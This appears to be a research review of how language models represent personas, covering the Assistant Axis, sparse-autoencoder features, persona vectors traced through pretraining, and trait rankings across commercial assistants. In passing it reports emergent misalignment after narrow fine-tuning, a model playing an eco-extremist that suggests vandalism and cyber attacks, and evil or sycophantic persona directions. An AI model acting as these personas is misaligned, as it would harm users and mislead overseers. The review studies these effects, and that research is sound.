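
Both follow-ups studied only dense models from the same three families, and the evidence for other models is less direct. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to study models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The feature that had weakened most in these models seemed to represent the assistant persona, and strengthening it again almost eliminated the misalignment. An Assistant-like direction can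 therefore be found without using a list of roles, though this doesn't show that it is the main way characters differ.

Researchers have mostly tested the behaviour of frontier and reasoning models. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and finds that many lose some of their assistant manner in long coding sessions. Neither a model's family nor its reasoning tier alone predicts how much it loses. Only a developer, or someone with the same access to the activations, can check whether characters are arranged in these models as they are in Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

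## What the leading dimension measures

Lu and colleagues read PC1 as a scale from role-playing to Assistant-like, but the roles at its two ends could also support other readings. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants write reports, while bards, ghosts and tricksters appear in poems and stories, so PC1 might separate explanatory text from narrative text. It might also separate formal style from expressive style, or competent characters from hapless ones. The default Assistant explains things in a measured tone and usually gets them right, so it would be near one end on any of these readings, and its position there doesn't settle which is correct.

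If PC1 mostly separates explanation from storytelling, finding it in three models is unsurprising, because that distinction appears throughout their training text. The result would show that the models learned the distinction, but we would learn little from it about whether their default characters are alike.

### Competence, formality and genre

The role lists are evidence that PC1 doesn't measure competence. If it did, the amateur and the procrastinator should be at its far end, but in Qwen and Llama they are among the extremes of PC2, opposite the swarm and the hive. The far end of PC1 has the bard, the trickster and the actor, who may be very good at what they do. Formality doesn't fit much better, since a leviathan or a prophet would presumably speak grandly and solemnly. The Assistant Axis doesn't simply measure goodness either. Lu and colleagues note that the angel and the demon are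 about equally far from the Assistant, although a model that has just played the demon gives more harmful answers.

Genre fits the lists best, and the trait analysis also points to prose style. In Qwen and Llama, the second trait component has "grounded" at one end and "rhetorical", "metaphorical" and "artistic" at the other, which sound like descriptions of writing. Qwen's Assistant Axis also has "grounded" near one end, with "dramatic" and "enigmatic" near the other. This axis therefore probably measures prose style in part, but we can't tell how much from a few labels.

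### What roles have in common with stories

*Many Are My Names* provides more direct evidence, from inside Google's Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model than the ones Lu and colleagues used. Its researchers worked with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x, apart from a constant, as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder learns roughly 65,000 directions d from many examples. Each weight f is zero or positive, and on any one token nearly all are zero. A direction together with its weight is a feature. To find out what a feature does, researchers raise or lower its weight and read what the model writes.

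The study compared three kinds of text. In the first, the default Assistant answered emotional messages from users. In the second, the model answered similar messages as a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories on request. The researchers first discarded features that were rare, about equally active everywhere or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt. They then steered with each remaining feature, had another model describe the effects across 72 pieces of text, and kept only those with a consistent effect. These steps cut the number of features at the middle of the three layers they examined from 31,357 to 225.

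Across the three layers, fifteen features make other speakers act more like the Assistant. One makes the speaker validate the user's feelings, and another makes it describe itself as an AI. The roles keep many of these features. The validation feature is active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four roles, including the dog. With one exception, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity are active in at most 2.2 percent of stories. When Gemma plays a dog, the dog is in some sense still the Assistant, unlike a dog in one of its stories.

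*Many Are My Names* also identifies 92 narrative features, which make writing more vivid and literary. When eleven of them are suppressed, the Assistant reappears, commenting on how it would write the story or giving a character its own mannerisms. These eleven are mostly active in stories, and nine are almost absent from ordinary Assistant text. Yet turning them up moves the model's activations from the Assistant toward the played roles, and turning them down moves the activations back. The effect is larger than random features with the same alignment would produce. So part of the difference between the Assistant and a played role is also a difference between the Assistant's ordinary text and stories.

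The researchers call this shared state "immersive simulation mode". One of the two features that show it most clearly is active in 4 percent of Assistant samples and in all the stories. The feature is active in nearly all samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45 percent for the English teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. Immersion can also occur when nobody has asked for a role. The same feature is active in 23 percent of the Assistant samples in which users express stress, and the Assistant may then become theatrical or add stage directions.

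The study found no feature that adds only the Assistant's way of speaking, which seems to be what remains when the immersive mode is off. This could explain why PC1 looks so much like genre. If most roles keep the features that mark the Assistant, those features vary little between roles, and PCA on the roles will mostly capture how immersed each one is. This explanation goes beyond what the study tested, since it used only four roles and 50-token answers. It also found a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B that is never active for the Assistant and almost always active for the roles.

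### How people judge one another

PC1 could also reflect the way people judge character in general. In 1968, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan analysed people's judgements of which traits go together. They found two main axes, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Psychologists now usually call these axes warmth and competence.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* looks for the same structure in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The human data are 77 million ratings of fictional characters, which volunteers gave in an online quiz on scales such as joyful to miserable. In these data, two traits are close if the same characters tend to score high on both. For the model, the researchers computed a direction for each scale from answers written at its two ends, and two traits are close if their directions correlate.

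Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the two sets of relations had a correlation of 0.77. Removing near-synonyms lowered it only to 0.71, so the match doesn't come only from pairs like "kind" and "caring". The prompts also named characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", so the match could reflect what people write about those characters. On the 220 traits where this could be tested, removing the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64. Familiar characters therefore account for some of the match, but not most of it.

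The first two components of the model's trait directions, competence and warmth, closely match the intellectual and social axes from 1968. The competence component resembles the reading of PC1 as competence, but it includes precise versus vague and factual versus exaggerating, which also distinguish a report from a ballad. It also comes from trait directions, so it may not be the dimension that Lu and colleagues found among roles.

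The researchers then had the model read lines spoken by 256 characters whose names they hadn't used in the prompts. Across all 385 traits, the profiles they computed from its activations had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. On the traits where the model and people agreed best, 7 percent of the characters had a negative correlation, because the way they talk doesn't match their personality. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold, though people rate him as warm. The lawyer Denny Crane is absent-minded and in decline but talks confidently, so he came out as focused and precise. These directions track how a character talks more than what the character is like. Role vectors are also averages over text, so PC1 may well place a muddled lawyer among the analysts if he sounds precise.

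The researchers tested only one model, but they expect other models trained on human language to have the same two axes because they think the structure is in the language itself. If they're right, models could share a leading dimension for reasons unrelated to assistants.

### The same inputs for every model

Because all three models got the same roles and questions, some of their agreement on PC1 probably comes from those inputs. The comparison with Gemma's base model has a similar problem, because that model read answers the post-trained Gemma had written.

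A control could estimate how much of the agreement comes from the text alone. It would use the same answers but none of the activations. For each role, one would count the words in all its answers, give less weight to words that every role uses, subtract the average over roles and run PCA. An alternative to word counts is a text embedding, for which a separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Either way, each role gets a score T on the leading dimension of the text. The agreement between models A and B that remains after allowing for T is the partial correlation:

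r(A, B given T) = (r_AB − r_AT · r_BT) / √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

Suppose two models' loadings correlate at 0.92 with each other. If each model's loadings also had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5 with the text score, the partial correlation controlling for that score would be 0.89, so text would explain hardly any of the agreement. If that hypothetical correlation were 0.95, the partial correlation would be only 0.18.

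A result like the second one wouldn't make PC1 meaningless. A role shows only in the text a model writes, so word counts may pick up real differences in character. But agreement among the three models would then show little more than that they can all distinguish one kind of text from another.

Nobody seems to have published this control for PC1, although several studies come close to parts of it. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) ran a similar decomposition on word counts from 4,509 simulated users, each assigned a persona and run by one of several models. The first dimension separated languages. The next few largely reflected which model had written the posts. Gemma, for example, often used "actually" and "stop". Persona topics, such as Ferraris, appeared in later dimensions. A control for PC1 should therefore analyse each model's answers separately,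 because differences in wording between models could otherwise hide the differences between roles.

Lu and colleagues embedded users' messages from long conversations, and the embeddings predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the model's next response fell on the Assistant Axis. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept responses near the Assistant end, while requests for creative writing in a particular voice moved them away. A user who asks for a rougher, more ironic draft hasn't asked the model to become someone else, so the shift away from the Assistant end looks more like a change of genre than of character.

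*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) shows how to check whether a direction reflects the tone of the words. The study's direction concerns deference to authoritative sources, but confident wording might have produced it, so the researchers fitted separate directions for pleasantness and emotional intensity, using a dictionary with scores for both. They also found that the authority direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis in all five model families they tested. Comparing PC1 with the same two tone directions would be fairly easy.

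The leading dimension also depends on the list of roles, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. Qin and colleagues used social roles, and their first component ran from individuals to institutions. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used an even more varied list, with personas for refusing, being frustrated, belonging to a culture and writing in emoji or capitals. Its first component ran from refusal to frustration, and style appeared only on the third.

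A result from Llama 3.1 70B partly answers both objections. In that model, presumably tested with the same materials, PC1 didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, so the roles and questions alone don't guarantee this separation. They could still account for much of the agreement among the three models that do show it.

### Keeping the words fixed

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) separated the effect of the speaker from that of the text by changing only the description of the speaker. Qwen 2.5 14B generated an answer under a neutral prompt and then processed it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations over it had to come from the description.

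Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and found a small set of persona directions common to all four. Nadaf also derived one set of directions from contrasts in style and another from contrasts in topic, and measured overlap as the average squared cosine, which is 0 for sets at right angles and 1 for identical sets. The persona set overlaps the style set by 0.18 and the topic set by 0.10, compared with about 0.0016 for random sets. About 82 percent of the persona set therefore lies outside the style set, but the two are far from independent.

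Nadaf tested only one model, and the contrast was reckless versus careful, not Assistant versus bard. Still, the result shows that a model can represent who is speaking separately from how the text is worded. The same method would work for PC1. A model could read the same neutral answer under each of the 275 role prompts, and if the roles still appeared in their usual order along PC1, the wording of the answer couldn't be the cause.

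*Where is the Mind?* includes a small experiment of this kind on the Assistant Axis itself. In a long conversation, Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claimed to be conscious. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and looks them up as it writes. The researchers shifted the stored results for only the model's own past turns toward the Assistant, leaving the transcript unchanged. They asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. A pure difference in wording can't explain this result, though it comes from a single conversation and the researchers call it preliminary.

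Steering also changes more than style. Under moderate steering away from the Assistant, Qwen's debugger introduced himself as Alex Carter in ordinary prose. In another test by Lu and colleagues, Llama was playing an eco-extremist and suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against a business. When steered toward the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators, which is also practical advice but not harmful.

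Other evidence ties character and style more closely together. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They found that in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, just three heads in one layer, which they call "style modulation heads", strongly influence six very different traits, including evil, humour and passion. In Qwen, disabling high-scoring heads, beginning with this layer, sharply reduced the traits and left scores on a test of general knowledge stable. But when they amplified harmful traits, steering these heads sometimes harmed general abilities more than steering elsewhere, and they conclude that harmful answers involve more than style.

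### Roles and personas

Whether PC1 is about style matters to philosophers who use persona space to ask what in a language model could count as a single mind. *Where is the Mind?* makes three claims about personas. First, a single direction can affect a wide range of behaviour, as when a model trained on a narrow harmful task says it would invite Hitler to dinner. Second, such directions together form a space with few dimensions. Third, this space contains stable regions that a model tends to settle into and is hard to push out of. The paper describes the second claim as promising but weakly supported, because the only evidence for it is the study by Lu and colleagues.

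On this view, a persona is a stable region with its own values and dispositions, and a role is a shallower performance by a persona. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin region. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the Voldemort persona does not. Most of the 275 characters would then be roles, and persona space would partly show how the Assistant performs them. That fits the finding that Gemma's roles keep many of the Assistant's features.

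A second small experiment in the same paper suggests that the axis may measure how Assistant-like the current writer is, even when that writer is the user. The researchers held Qwen's replies near the Assistant end and compared the activations with those from an ordinary run of the same conversation. While the model read the user's messages, its position on the axis was nearly the same in both runs. The researchers suggest that the model uses the axis during those turns to represent the user.

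### If PC1 is partly style

If PC1 measured style, most of Lu and colleagues' measurements would still hold. The three models would still order the roles in nearly the same way, and the Assistant Axis would still affect what a model claims to be and how it responds to harmful requests. The axis also only partly aligns with PC1, so it can contain things that PC1 misses, such as being an AI.

However, a shared PC1 would not imply a shared character. A blunt assistant and a gushing one can both write clear explanations, so both would be near the same end of PC1. The similarity on PC1 would also be easier to explain. Any large collection of text contains both manuals and novels, so pretraining could produce the dimension, and a model that mostly answers questions will be at the explanatory end. Copying between developers would matter mainly for finer traits, such as warmth, humour and the habit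 of adding caveats.

One dimension can miss a lot about an Assistant, as Qwen's Chinese-speaking Assistant shows. Yoo and colleagues found that, among Qwen's defaults in non-English languages, the Chinese one is closest to the Assistant end of the English axis. Yet the direction from played roles to the Assistant in Chinese has an average cosine of only 0.51 with the corresponding directions in other non-English languages, which average 0.79 with one another. The words they found at the Assistant end of the Chinese direction include "adherence", which fits their suspicion that this Assistant is partly defined by following rules.

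## Persona directions before post-training

Post-training might create the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, or the direction might already exist in the base model, with post-training only moving the model's default character along it. Researchers can check by looking for the direction in base models. If it's there, the character must come at least partly from the text those models learn from.

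### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind. In the first, they compared Gemma 2 27B with its own base version. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so each activation in one version still roughly corresponds to the same activation in the other, and directions in the two can be compared with a plain cosine. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts. The default Assistant lay at one end of the first component in the base model too. For each role, the vectors from the two versions had a cosine above 0.99.

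The last figure may be weaker evidence than it looks, because whatever all the role vectors share can dominate their cosine similarity unless it is subtracted first. Suppose a consultant's vector is (4, 3, 100) and a ghost's is (−4, −3, 100). Their first two numbers are opposite, yet their cosine is 0.995 because they share a large third number. The components were computed from vectors with the average already subtracted, so the 0.93 is better evidence.

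A bigger problem is that the base model only read answers that post-trained Gemma had written. The result shows that the base model can tell these characters apart in nearly the same terms as the post-trained model, but not that it would produce the same range of characters in its own writing. It also doesn't show that the base model has a default character, since the post-trained model also wrote the "default Assistant" text in this test.

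In the second test, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed unfinished sentences. They did this by adding the Assistant Axis from each model's post-trained version to the base version's activations. Three of the sentence openings were about purpose, such as "My job is to", and two were about traits, such as "People would say I am". Each base model generated 400 completions per opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

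Steering toward the Assistant made both base models describe more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and far fewer religious or spiritual purposes. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma mentioned fewer outgoing traits and fewer anxious or impatient ones, while Llama mentioned fewer creative and curious ones. Llama 3.1 70B's PC1 didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, so the axis can have a recognisable meaning in a base model even where PC1 represents something else.

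Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI. The categories for purpose, which they chose after summarising the completions, are consistent with this. They include therapy, coaching, religion, medicine and family roles but not AI systems, so presumably few completions described one.

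The direction in this test also comes from the post-trained models. The test shows that the direction already has a meaning in the base models, but not that they use it to arrange their own characters. Marks and colleagues cite the study as direct evidence that post-training picks out one region of a persona space that already exists. To support that claim fully, one would want directions extracted from text that a base model wrote.

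### Tracing traits through pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions in this way from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). They used 17 checkpoints, most of them from early in pretraining, and followed four traits: evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

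Researchers usually extract a persona direction by instructing the model to show the trait. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them a description of a man called Alex instead. In one pair of opposite descriptions, Alex either plans his every action to make other people suffer or is a natural helper with a strong ethical compass. The model then continued the text from an unfinished situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and twenty situations.

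GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low on either. As with other trait directions, the persona vector v is the difference between the average activations for the two versions of Alex. To steer with it, they changed the activation h at one layer as the model wrote:

h ← h + c · μ · v / |v|

The formula scales v to length 1, then multiplies it by μ, the typical length of activations at that layer in the model being steered, and by c, which sets the strength. Including μ makes checkpoints comparable, because the typical length changes a lot during pretraining. An added vector of length 10 would be half as long as an activation of length 20 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. The effect of steering is the average trait score on twenty new situations with the vector added,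 minus the score without it.

Usable directions appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was either incoherent or didn't express the trait, so the method can't show whether the directions already existed. The directions strengthened at different rates. The evil direction reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one still had little effect at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this difference to how common and how simple each trait is, since malice is widespread online and humour takes more skill with language.

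The directions kept changing after they appeared. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, and this rose steadily, with most of the change early on. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of more than 70 degrees, though still closer than chance would produce. The early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but later ones steered it more strongly. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has 30 percent of its length along that direction, so adding it also moves the model that way.

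Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits the same direction rather than rebuilding it, but another of their experiments gives some reason for caution about calling it the same. In addition to the evil vector from descriptions, they extracted one from dialogues and one from short stories. Any two of the three had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each made the model's text more evil in nearly every format they tried. The description vector more often produced characters who hurt people after a blow to their pride, while the dialogue vector more often produced characters who justified harm by their ideals. Because quite different directions can raise the same score, steering with an early vector shows that it still works, but not that the model has kept one particular direction throughout. The average increases in this comparison were also modest, at 10 to 13 points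 out of 100.

Post-training reduced how far a push of a given strength along these directions moves the model. SFT weakened only the impolite direction, which makes sense because the example answers are polite. The evil and sycophantic directions lost much of their effect at the next stage, DPO. RLVR reduced the effects only slightly further, and the directions still had some effect at the end.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data with a different recipe. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. Most of them also steered the finished Apertus assistant, generally with larger effects than in OLMo-3. The exception was evil, whose vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant when they came from before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion pretraining tokens.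 Directions found early in pretraining therefore don't always steer the model after post-training.

None of the four traits is typical of the Assistant, and developers try to remove at least three of them. The study didn't trace the Assistant Axis or traits such as calm and methodical. The opposite ends of the directions it did trace are more relevant. The opposite of the evil Alex is a helper who gives thoughtful advice, and the opposite of the impolite Alex is warm and patient. OLMo-3 must therefore have been able to distinguish helpful people from malicious ones within its first 12 billion training tokens. But the published results cover only steering toward the four named traits, so they don't show whether steering the other way would produce anything like an assistant.

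### What post-training keeps and what it adds

Marks and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version too. If post-training had replaced the base model's features, the autoencoder would describe the post-trained model's activations poorly.

Some of the inherited features concern characters. One feature in GPT-4o strongly controls whether the model becomes broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and in pretraining text it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Other features respond to text about chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, or about computer-controlled characters in video games, and are often active when a user talks to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, in which case researchers would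 mostly find the inherited ones and overestimate their share.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for the new features directly in Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for the base and chat versions, with a separate direction for each feature in each version. If a feature's direction in the base model has length zero, post-training seems to have created that feature.

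Minder and colleagues found that most of the features that looked new under the standard method were not. The standard method penalises long directions during training. The penalty can shrink a direction to zero even though the base model makes some use of the feature. The base model may also represent the same concept by combining other features. To catch such cases, they took a feature's direction in the chat model and found the multiple of it, β, that best accounts for each model's activations. They then compared the two multiples:

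ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio ν near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it's about equally present in both. If the best multiple were 0.9 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, ν would be 0.89, and post-training could hardly have created the feature.

An improved crosscoder revealed a set of features that belong only to the chat model. Several concern refusal, each with its own triggers. Others respond to false information, to personal questions asked of the model, or to the markers that separate speakers' turns. Post-training seems to have added features for things that are rare in ordinary text, such as someone asking a computer program about itself.

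*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can tell their own writing from that of people and other models, even when given only a sentence or two, and that base models can't. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, because that is the character post-training mostly shapes. A base model may have the directions for patience and warmth, but it has no single character of its own to recognise.

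### Available characters and the chosen one

Pretraining evidently supplies much of the material for the Assistant, but it also supplies material for other characters, so having that material can't explain why developers ended up with the Assistant in particular. For example, the evil direction was among the first to become usable in OLMo-3, but that doesn't mean the model was bound to become an evil assistant.

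Under the persona selection model, post-training can't select a character whose prior probability is zero, however many training examples favour it. Every account of the Assistant's origin, including the job and copying explanations, therefore requires the character to have some probability before post-training. The text explanation also requires the helpful professional to be a likely speaker at that stage, at least when one person asks a question and another answers. Extracting a direction doesn't measure that likelihood, but one could estimate it by giving a base model a plain question and noting who seems to be answering.

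*Who Put the I in AI?* comes close to this, although it was designed to study claims about consciousness. It asked small base models questions such as "Are you conscious?" in several formats, including a plain question and answer and a story about a chatbot. One of them, Pythia-410M, was trained on the Pile, a text collection from before chatbot transcripts were common. Only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and a manual check found all 62 to be accidental. The speakers were usually people who fitted the format, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter.

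The base version of OLMo 2 1B learned from more recent text, and 29 percent of its continuations mentioned an AI in the third person. It wrote in the first person as an AI much less often, about six times for every hundred third-person mentions. Of these first-person continuations, 74 percent came from the prompt format that asked for a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a plain question, the model wrote as an AI in 0.8 percent of continuations. After post-training, it wrote as an AI 195 times for every hundred third-person mentions.

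Even after post-training, the OLMo 2 assistant had not fully learned to present itself as an AI. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning.

These results agree with Lu and colleagues' steering test, in which steering toward the Assistant end of the axis produced human helpers. But the results don't show how likely the speaker is to be a helpful professional, because the study recorded whether the speaker was an AI but not whether the speaker was patient or methodical. The models are also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

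### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Finding a direction in a base model doesn't rule out copying, because recent pretraining text includes the output of earlier chatbots.

*Who Put the I in AI?* measured one sign of such text by counting the phrase "as an AI language model" in several collections:

| Collection | Used for | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 0 |
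| Dolma v1.7 | Stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text | 0.28 |
| Instruction mixture | SFT of OLMo 2 | about 2,400 to 2,900 |

Dolma has about 2.6 trillion tokens, so its rate comes to roughly 700 occurrences. The instruction mixture has some 1,700 in well under a billion tokens. OLMo 2's base model picked up the habit of speaking as an AI early in training, at a low level that stayed flat for the rest of the four trillion tokens. This contradicted the study's prediction that the model would pick up the habit gradually from the web. For this habit, the example answers that developers chose mattered far more than web text.

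A stock phrase is a poor measure of manner, however, because a chatbot's web page about dog walking may be courteous, orderly and full of caveats without ever mentioning an AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common AI-written pages are in Common Crawl, the source of much of developers' pretraining text. The researchers ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the researchers estimated the error rates from labelled texts and pages from before 2022, then corrected for them.

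The share of pages with text that an AI had written or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 percent in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 percent on the most connected ones. A developer who favours well-known sites would therefore collect less of this text, but still a good deal. These are shares of pages, not of words, and developers filter the crawl before training, so the share in any one model's data could be quite different.

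The models in the base-model tests are older and were trained on much less AI-generated text. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 came out in mid-2024, and the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that the share of such text was about 2 percent in early 2023 and 11 percent in January 2025. A few percent of a web crawl is still a lot of text, perhaps enough for a model to learn what a chatbot sounds like. The therapists and consultants in Lu and colleagues' completions probably come more from the many pages where real therapists and consultants advertise, but the experiment can't separate the two sources.

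OLMo-3's early evil direction is less likely to come from copying chatbot text, because chatbots seldom write malicious text and people have written plenty of it. If the phrase "as an AI language model" were as common in OLMo-3's training text as it is in Dolma, it would appear only three or four times in the first 12 billion tokens, though the actual training text is newer and may contain more. The source of the direction's helpful end is harder to judge, since chatbots write that way all the time.

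Pythia would allow a cleaner test. Its developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, and its pretraining text doesn't contain the phrase. Researchers could give it the descriptions of Alex, extract the same four directions, and then look for something like the Assistant Axis in its own writing. Finding these would rule out chatbot text as their source. A failure to find them would be harder to interpret, because Pythia is a weak model and might write too badly for the method to work.

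## The traits that frontier assistants show and report

Because outsiders can't record the activations of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, they compare what these assistants write. Some researchers have offered assistants a choice of traits and checked which ones they adopt, and others have given them questionnaires about themselves. Assistants from competing companies are most alike in their orderly, businesslike manner and in how warmly they describe themselves. They differ more in playfulness and in how consistently they avoid what developers discourage.

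### A contest among 144 traits

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested nine assistants that were current in early 2026. Four were closed models (GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) and five had open weights (Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity-Mini). To save money, the researchers mostly chose companies' smaller models, such as Claude Haiku instead of Claude Opus, and they expect the results to hold for the larger ones.

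The method and the list of 144 traits come from earlier work on training a model's character. In each trial, a system prompt names two traits, such as "structured" and "poetic", and tells the assistant to adopt one of them for the conversation without revealing its choice. A judge model then identifies which trait the assistant's answer shows. Each assistant went through 10,256 trials, nearly one for each of the 10,296 possible pairs, so each trait appeared in about 142 trials.

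The researchers chose GLM-4.5 Air as the judge because it was the strongest base model available to them. A post-trained judge might have favoured answers like its own. For a similar reason, they left the GLM assistants out of the comparison.

The judge's decisions become scores through the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Each assistant gets its own table, in which the traits are the players and 1000 is a neutral rating. In the standard version of the system, two formulas do the work:

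E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A ← R_A + K (S_A − E_A)

R_A and R_B are the current ratings of traits A and B, and E_A is the predicted chance that the assistant picks trait A. S_A is 1 if the assistant picks trait A and 0 otherwise. K sets how much a single trial can change a rating.

Suppose K is 32 and all traits start at 1000. In the first trial, the assistant picks structured over poetic. Each trait had a predicted 0.5 chance of being picked, so structured gains 16 points and poetic loses 16. Structured then beats playful, which is still at 1000. Structured's predicted chance of winning was 0.52, so it gains 15 points and reaches 1031. If it then loses a rematch with poetic, it drops by 18 points, because it was predicted to win.

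The creative traits in GPT-5.1's table, such as poetic, artistic and playful, have an average rating of 757, the lowest among the nine assistants. On the chess rating scale, a trait rated 757 would be chosen over a neutral one about one time in five.

### Where the nine assistants agree

The trait "structured" ranks first of 144 for six of the nine assistants, and second, sixth and ninth for the others. Systematic, methodical and analytical also rank high for all nine. Methodical was also among the five traits closest to Gemma's default in activation space. Foolish and sycophantic are in the bottom fifteen for every assistant, and all nine tend to avoid being remorseful too.

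To compare whole tables, Krishna and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between a trait's ranks in two tables and n is the number of traits. The result is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average across the 36 pairs of assistants is 0.763. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are the most alike, at 0.906, and Qwen and Trinity are the least alike, at 0.636.

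A correlation of 0.763 means that a trait's ranks in two tables typically differ by about 29 places (root mean square). The typical difference is 18 places for Claude and GPT-5.1 and 35 for Qwen and Trinity. For two unrelated tables it would be 59. The nine assistants share a general order of preference, but even the most similar pair can rank a particular trait noticeably differently.

The rankings differ most in the middle of the tables. The standard deviation of a trait's nine ranks averages 22.5 places for traits in positions 51 to 100, compared with about 9 near the top and 16 near the bottom. It is 37 for poetic, 35 for contemplative and 31 for playful. Nine ranks drawn at random would have a standard deviation of roughly 42, so the assistants hardly agree on poetic at all.

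Arithmetic accounts for some of this pattern. A trait can average close to rank 1 only if all nine assistants rank it highly, so traits at the very top must show little disagreement. But a trait needs real agreement among the assistants to average that high. If the nine tables were unrelated, the best average among the 144 traits would probably be around 35th place, whereas structured averages between second and third. The disagreement in the middle is real too, since all nine assistants could have ranked poetic about 70th.

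Every assistant rates Assistant-like traits above creative ones, but the gap is smaller for Grok, Qwen and Ministral, which rate creative traits close to the neutral score of 1000. Their ratings as a whole also cluster around 1000. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two tendencies and suggest that the more creative assistants have a more neutral identity.

Inconsistent choices would produce much the same pattern. If an assistant picked traits at random, or if the judge couldn't tell which trait it had picked, every rating would stay near 1000. The creative traits would then appear to have risen, since they are well below 1000 in the more consistent assistants. Testing the same assistant twice would show how much of the bunching is noise, but the paper reports no such test. It would also help in interpreting the other correlations. For example, if two runs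 of Claude had a correlation of only 0.92, Claude and GPT-5.1 would be about as similar as this method could show.

### A tacit consensus

Krishna and colleagues interpret these results as a "tacit consensus between model developers" about how the best assistant behaves. This is close to the job explanation, in which developers select the same character because it suits the work. However, the experiment measures only the finished assistants, which would look equally similar if developers had trained them on one another's outputs, or had started from the same web pages and let the most common sort of helpful professional emerge.

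The paper calls the similarity "overdetermined" because the companies train on similar text, hire from overlapping pools of annotators and work under similar safety constraints. Two companies that hire the same annotators could end up with the same character without either having a view, even a tacit one, about what it should be.

Krishna and colleagues put GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 through the same trials, and the comparison offers a little more evidence about causes. They think the two models very likely share a base model. If so, the differences between them come from later training.

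| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
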